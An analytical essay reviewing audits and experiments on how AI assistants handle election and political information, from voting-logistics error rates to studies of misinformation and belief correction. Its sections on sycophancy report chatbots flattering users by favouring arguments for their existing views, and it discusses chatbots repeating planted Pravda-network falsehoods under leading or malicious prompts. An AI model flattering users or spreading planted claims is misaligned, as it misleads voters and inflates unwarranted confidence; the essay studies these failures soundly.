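Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. The testers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting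 logistics were inaccurate or outdated. It also reports that 5.9% of these logistics answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. So more than half of the faulty answers probably contained mistakes that wouldn't have stopped anyone voting.

Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. A third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample was evenly divided among the seven services, the other four averaged about 7%. The services refused, returned an error message or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

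Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The objection is reasonable in principle, since voters use the app, where the company tries to direct people to accurate voting information, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

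States United, an American organisation that works on elections, found much lower error rates. In autumn 2025, its researchers found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI summaries. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 more responses about voting in three states and found no errors.

That zero is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because partway through the second round Google began answering many election questions with a bare list of links, which can't contain a false statement about a deadline. All 79 responses in one of the three test conditions took this form. ChatGPT still wrote out answers, but when asked who was running for governor, it left out at least one candidate 89% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its responses. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one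 common failure*, describes a similar pattern in other tests, where chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

ChatGPT's failure rates of zero in February and one in ten in October don't necessarily mean that it got worse. The October test covered more states and counted outdated answers as failures, and voting details tend to change as an election approaches. Differences between tests also make it hard to say how much assistants have improved since 2024. That year, the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson rated half of the election answers from five models inaccurate, according to Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*.

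Suppose, for illustration, that Americans have 100 million conversations with assistants in a week, and that 0.51% of them concern elections or voting, as on Claude. That makes 510,000 conversations. If people ask how to vote in a fifth of these, and 5.9% of them get a misleading answer, about 6,000 people a week are at risk of making a mistake. Some will check the answer, and others would have made the same mistake without AI. But each of the rest may lose a vote, whereas a false story about a candidate usually has to overcome years of party loyalty before it affects a vote.

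### What loaded questions do to the error rate

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots on falsehoods that are already circulating. In its August 2025 audit, it put ten false claims to each of ten chatbots in three ways. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally, another assumed it was true, and the third asked for help spreading it, for instance by writing an article. The chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

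Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts push the chatbot towards the falsehood, which raises the average. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in response to 10% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 65% of malicious ones. NewsGuard's method would give it a failure rate of 35%. If 90% of real users' prompts were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, the rate would be about 12%. Even that rate would apply only to subjects on which a false claim was circulating.

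The malicious prompts test whether a propagandist can use an assistant to write material, which is part of the argument about mass production. They don't test whether the assistant misleads its user, because that user already knows the claim is false. Leading questions are more relevant here, since someone who half believes a rumour may well ask why the supposed event happened rather than whether it did. In a toolkit that accompanies their study, the EBU and BBC list oversensitivity to a question's wording among the faults developers should fix.

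Roughly half of the 17-point rise in a year, from 18% to 35%, came from chatbots answering questions they would once have refused. In August 2024, they declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's prompts, and a year later they answered all of them. Among the prompts they did answer, the failure rate rose from about 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. Users may like getting more answers, but the change exposes them to more falsehoods.

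### Whether Russian sites have planted falsehoods in chatbots

A network of about 150 websites known as Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, so some researchers suspect that they are meant to get the claims into chatbots' answers, either through the text collected to train language models or through the searches that chatbots run before they answer. If this worked, the claims would reach many more people, through an assistant they trust.

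In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the claims about 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a later audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, examined 416 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok to questions connected with Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the responses repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. In most of the responses that referred to a Pravda site, the chatbot warned that the source was unverified or disputed.

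Differences in the prompts could explain most of this gap. The chatbots NewsGuard tested could have repeated false claims for only 5% of neutral prompts and still reached 33% overall if they did so for about 47% of the leading and malicious ones, which is quite plausible. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard wouldn't share its prompts, and that it counted some answers as failures even though they urged caution. Both audits are small, and the second covered only 13 questions and four chatbots.

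The references to Pravda sites were concentrated on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered, so Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids rather than successful manipulation. On their account, a chatbot that searches for an obscure claim about a Ukrainian official may find only the site that invented it.

This explanation is more convincing than the idea that the network has corrupted the models themselves, since a link in an answer shows only what the chatbot found when it searched. But an operator can also exploit a data void deliberately, and knowing that nobody else writes about a subject gives them a strong incentive to do so. The user gets the same false answer under either explanation, and the main practical difference is in how to fix it. Better search filters and more reporting on neglected subjects would fix a data void, whereas falsehoods learned in training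 would remain in the model until its developer removed them.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Same study, calculated from its appendix | Significant factual inaccuracy | 17% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Repeating a known falsehood, mostly after loaded prompts | 35% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Repeating a Russian falsehood | 5% |
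| States United, early 2026 | Factual error about voting | 0% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated answer about voting | 13.9% |
| Same test | Answer that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

### Telling users what they want to hear

An assistant can also mislead people without making a factual error, by agreeing with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. A person who hears only the arguments for their own view may become more certain than the evidence justifies.

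*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. The experiment adapts a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Most guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two", when the real rule might be "any three rising numbers".

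Suppose you think these two rules are equally likely, and that only one in ten random examples of the broader rule would go up by two. An agreeable assistant offers 8, 10, 12 because it fits your guess. If you mistake this for a random example, it should make you 91% confident that you are right, and a second such example should make you 99% confident. But you have learned nothing, because the assistant would have chosen the same examples whichever rule was true.

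In an experiment, 557 people tried to find the rule behind a number puzzle using examples from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot raised their confidence and hindered discovery of the rule about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Participants who got examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often. That is a large effect, but these people depended on the chatbot for their evidence, whereas someone who asks about immigration has other sources.

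*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results. In the study, 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or judging a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no conversation, and made their decision.

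The ordinary chatbot flattered people. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, which would be 5.5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen.

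The likely reason is that even a flattering answer usually contained something the person hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14, so people had some reason to feel surer. Confidence also rose, by 0.12, in tasks that depended on personal preference, where nobody can check whether the increase was justified.

Flattery still had its own effect. The more sycophantic version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and it no longer clearly brought people closer together. But it didn't push them further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found their ordinary chatbot about as sycophantic as the average one, so the result shouldn't depend on an unusually restrained model.

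Other experiments have found more harm, but mostly by comparing chatbots at opposite extremes. Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss four divisive political issues with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a personal conflict than a chatbot designed not to flatter them. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic one reduced people's willingness or the other one increased it.

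These studies also provide evidence on whether companies will make the problem worse. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, which gives companies a reason to supply flattery. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like a moderate amount of agreement, in which case current products may already be close to what they want.

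The more serious limitation is that participants had a short conversation about a task they had just been given. A choice in an economics game is easier to change than a belief someone has defended to their family for years, and an assistant might affect such a belief only after many conversations.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also reduce false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they had given. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

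The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded after two months. Such persistence is unusual, because chatbots' effects on political opinions had mostly disappeared within months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

But this chatbot, like the campaign chatbots, was instructed to change people's minds, and the participants were in a paid study. With an everyday assistant, a believer would have to raise the subject, and the assistant would have to disagree instead of flattering them. The experiment shows that a chatbot can correct false beliefs, but we don't know how often ordinary chatbots do.

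*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), a Caltech-led study, tested whether AI could be used for prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 5,432 registered voters took part. One group received an AI-made refutation of rumours about voter fraud or outdated voter rolls, and the other received AI-made material on a neutral subject. In both groups, some people read an article and most talked to a chatbot that used the same information. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours.

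People who had received the refutation agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the others did, on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers questioned 4,385 participants again after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. Agreement also fell by almost half a point for rumours that the material hadn't mentioned. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but this effect was no longer clear after the vote, when Republicans became much more confident because their candidate had won.

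These effects are much smaller than those Costello and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the Caltech study included everyone, not just believers. Democrats started at about 2.5 on the scale, so they had little room to fall. The Caltech chatbot also followed a script, whereas Costello and colleagues' model could respond freely to each person's evidence.

Linegar and colleagues report that the article worked about as well as the chatbot against the rumours. If so, an election office could publish a page of text instead of running a chatbot. But only 624 people were in the article groups, compared with 4,808 in the chatbot groups. A rough calculation from the margin of error suggests that the study would usually have detected a difference between the formats only if it was at least about half a point, which is more than the whole effect of 0.32. So the chatbot could be considerably better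 or worse than the article, and the study would probably have missed the difference.

People can learn from assistants even when they have no false belief to correct. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 young voters with no party affiliation talked to a chatbot about the policies they cared about. Semra Sevi, who led the work, reports large gains in knowledge.

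### What people would otherwise have read

An assistant with a 14% error rate might still be more accurate than the sources it replaces. If people who searched the web or asked a friend about voting went wrong 20% of the time, switching to the assistant would reduce their mistakes. None of the audits graded those other sources in the same way. The EBU and BBC's journalists, for example, didn't apply their five criteria to ordinary news articles, some of which would surely have failed on context.

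*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the right comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 2,858 people in Britain to research political issues with a chatbot or an ordinary web search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This is better evidence about harm than any error rate, because it measures what people believed afterwards. However, the researchers chose the issues, so they couldn't test the obscure or fast-changing questions that people bring to assistants themselves, which assistants answer worst.

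The same error may do more harm when people trust its source more. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Someone who gets one confidently worded answer may stop there, when ten conflicting search results would have given them a reason to keep looking.

Costello and colleagues followed participants for two months after a single conversation, the longest follow-up in any of these experiments on beliefs. Nobody has measured what happens to the beliefs of people who consult the same assistant every day for years. Over that time, assistants could also change the material they depend on, which an experiment lasting one afternoon can't detect. The Financial Times said it had lost 25% to 30% of the readers who used to arrive through search engines. If AI answers keep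 taking readers from the outlets that do the reporting, there may be more subjects on which an assistant has no reliable source to repeat.
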